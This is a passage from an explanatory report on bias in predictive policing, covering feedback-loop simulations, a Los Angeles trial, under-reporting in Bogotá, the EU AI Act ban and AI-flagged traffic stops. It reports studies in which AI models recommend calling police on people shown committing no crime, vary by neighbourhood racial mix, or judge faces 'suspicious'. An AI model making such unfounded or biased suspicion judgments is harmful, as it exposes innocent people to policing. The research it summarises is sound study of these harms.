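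When crime is equal, North's share of patrols under this rule settles at a random value instead of moving to half or running away toward an extreme. The probabilities of the possible values depend only on the number of records at the start. With 11 and 10 records, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that North's final share would be between about 42% and 63%. A force that ended up at 63% could not learn from its records that crime was equal.

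When crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the one with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. Sending every patrol to the second district could take a very long time. If each district started with ten records, then ignoring random variation, the second would still get only about 65% of patrols after the police had recorded 15,000 crimes.

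Calls from the public weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where patrols are. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland where dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug crime would send 56.7% of them to the area with more of it. When the records contained only crimes that patrols discovered, the simulated force eventually sent all its patrols there. If crimes reported by residents get the same weight as discovered ones, their formula gives about 60%. The remaining error is small, provided that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

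### Discarding some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the feedback loop by discarding some of the crime records that patrols produce. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, and the police spend 90 days in North and 10 in South, finding one crime a day. They will have 90 new records from North and 10 from South. The correction discards each record with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. On average, that removes 90% of North's records and 10% of South's, leaving nine from each. In simulations with this correction, both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm settled close to the true division of crime, though PredPol's forecasts still fluctuated considerably.

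The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts. In the example with 11 and 10 records, South never gets a patrol, so the police would discard every new record from North and learn nothing. The method also assumes that officers discover and record crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they make arrests in North for offenses that they would only give a warning for in South, the correction will leave that difference in the data.

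Police can also create a feedback loop without advanced software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive systems in Baltimore with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to find areas with a lot of past crime. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some simulations, the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods.

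### The Los Angeles trial

These simulations all depend on assumptions about what officers do on patrol. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial with real officers. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A PredPol-type algorithm drew the map on some days and a crime analyst drew it on others, in random order, and the officers didn't know which had drawn it. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

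The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same on both kinds of day. In the third, they were lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

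The trial is good evidence that replacing analysts with the algorithm did not, by itself, shift arrests towards Black and Latino people, but it does not show that either method was fair. The analysts also worked with police information, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were already biased.

The researchers also counted only arrests, which make up about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. If officers had stopped more Black drivers inside the algorithm's boxes without arresting them, the results would not show it. Brantingham and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the share of stops ending in arrest would have had to fall for total arrests to stay the same.

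The trial also could not detect a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues point out that it did not examine where police would concentrate after using the software for a long time. Any loop would also have affected both kinds of map, because they alternated in the same divisions and crimes recorded on the analysts' days could influence the algorithm's later maps, and vice versa.

The Markup (2021), a news outlet, describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders, so some of the researchers had an interest in the result. The software's benefits are also uncertain. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

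### When only victims report

Vendors often answer the feedback argument by saying that their software learns from victims' reports. Victims and witnesses do make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Patrols may also produce too few arrests to start a feedback loop. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols produced four arrests.

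But Akpinar and colleagues' own simulation shows that forecasts can be badly skewed even when none of the data comes from patrols. They based it on Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey asks about 10,000 people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the district of Usaquén, 18% had been victims within half a year, and 13% of those victims had reported it, or about 23 of every 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, another district, 13% had been victims and 28% of them had reported it, or about 36 of every 1,000 residents. Kennedy therefore looks more dangerous than Usaquén in crime reports, although a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

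The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones and fitted a model much like PredPol's to the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 6% of the city. Usaquén received 20% of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy received 126%. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims go to the police, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime, counting both reported and unreported, as one in Kennedy for the model to select it.

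Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots much closer to the true number. It did less to put them in the right places, because it raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same proportion and so can't identify which streets had the unreported crimes.

In Oakland, the main harm was excessive policing of places that were already heavily policed. In the Bogotá simulation, people who seldom report crime also lose protection. It is hard to guess which groups this would affect in another city. Black Americans, for example, are not necessarily the least likely to report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of assaults by Black people on Black victims were reported to the police, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

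Victims' reports can also contain prejudice. A resident who calls about a "suspicious" man is reporting a social judgment rather than an event such as a missing bicycle.

### Asking a model whether to call the police

Owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras can post clips of strangers on an app called Neighbors. For *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed frames from 928 of these clips to three models, now several generations old. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. Paid annotators had judged that 39% of the clips showed a theft or a break-in.

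| Share of answers, leaving out refusals | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Advised calling the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Advised calling the police when the clip showed no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |

The models often recommended calling the police after saying that there was no crime or declining to say. This isn't always inconsistent, since a person might sensibly call about someone who is trying car doors but has not yet opened one. But after the researchers controlled for time of day and neighbourhood, Claude was about as likely to recommend calling the police about a person waiting at the door as about one breaking into a home. The models became harsher when the question changed from what was happening to what should be done, whereas people in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment became more lenient when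 they had to decide whether someone had broken a rule.

None of the models recommended calling the police more often for people with darker skin, and Gemini did so slightly less often. However, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after the researchers accounted for what the person was doing, local incomes and several other factors. GPT-4 recommended calling the police about 16 percentage points less often in a neighbourhood that was 80% white than in one that was 30% white, and Gemini about 8 points less often. The researchers didn't tell the models where the clips came from, so the models may have responded to something about the houses or streets.

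This result is fragile. GPT-4 refused to answer so often that its figures come from only 257 clips. Without the adjustments, Gemini was more likely to recommend calling the police for real crimes in mostly white neighbourhoods (65%) than elsewhere (52%). When the clip showed no crime, no model recommended calling the police significantly more often in one kind of neighbourhood than the other. Owners also chose which clips to post, and Jain and colleagues cite research finding that people on the app disproportionately portray people of colour as suspicious. The figures may therefore not apply to ordinary visitors.

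### Newer tests of suspicion

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on photographs of 1,505 faces. The questions included whether the person looked suspicious in a public place, and whether they looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The correct answer to eight of the nine multiple-choice questions about law and security was "Cannot tell". GPT-5.2 answered 86% of these questions correctly, while Llama 3.2 Vision, an older open model, answered 7% correctly.

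Across the eight models, the rate of damaging answers on these questions differed by an average of about two percentage points between racial groups and slightly less between men and women. A two-point gap can still matter, because a model that calls 1% of one group suspicious and 3% of another is three times as likely to call a member of the second group suspicious. Khazaie and colleagues did not test whether the gaps were statistically significant. They consider the unsupported judgments a bigger failure than the differences between groups, and calling people suspicious because of their faces would be unfounded even if a model did it equally to everyone.

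Race can also affect how models judge places. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), four models, including GPT-5.1, classified street scenes as safe or unsafe. Compared with using no persona, giving a model a white persona changed the share of scenes it called unsafe by no more than about three percentage points. Black and Native American personas generally raised that share the most. The models may have been applying a stereotype, or predicting that people in those groups feel less safe.

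Some researchers build systems to detect suspicious people. *Transformer-Driven Multimodal Fusion for Explainable Suspiciousness Estimation in Visual Surveillance* (Yadav and Kumar, 2025) describes one that combines objects, facial expressions and body language into a "suspiciousness score". Yadav and Kumar report high accuracy on a large annotated dataset, but as with Perceptive Automata's network, this measures only agreement with the annotations. Scoring visible objects leaves less room for opinion, though Correll found in his shooter experiments that stereotypes can affect even decisions about whether a man is holding a gun.

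### What the law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them (automatically evaluating their personal characteristics) or assessing their personality. The law firm Freshfields says the aim is to ensure that people are judged on what they actually do.

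The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. A map of likely burglaries generally falls outside it, even if the map is based on skewed reports, because the map does not assess a person. The Act also allows software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

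Lum and Isaac describe an American case much closer to what the ban targets. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which used locations and arrest data to predict who might become involved in violence. A European force with a similar list might argue that it doesn't rely solely on profiling because arrests are facts about conduct, although arrests also depend on where police patrol.

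The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on interpreting the prohibition, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the Act's prohibited practices.

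In the UK, campaigners are still asking for binding rules. The civil liberties group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that forces use predictive algorithms without oversight. It wants independent tests before police use any system on the public, a right to challenge decisions, and a regulator. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign goes further, seeking a ban on "crime-predicting" police technology. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on AI systems that profile people by risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

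### Suspicious drivers in the United States

According to *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026), the Associated Press revealed in 2025 that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search records from licence-plate cameras and flag vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. Laperruque also describes a woman who was pulled over in September 2025 while on a road trip through several states. The officer said he was with the FBI and told her that her driving pattern had triggered a flag.

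Financial records may now contribute to such stops. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

Laperruque uses "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI supplies the justification for a police action. If such a system learns from earlier stops, it will have the same problem of selective labels as search records, because nobody finds out what was in the cars that were never searched. An officer can be asked what she saw if the suspicion was her own, but when she acts on a flag, she may know only that the software produced it. She may not know whether the pattern came from how smugglers drive or from whom earlier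 officers chose to stop.
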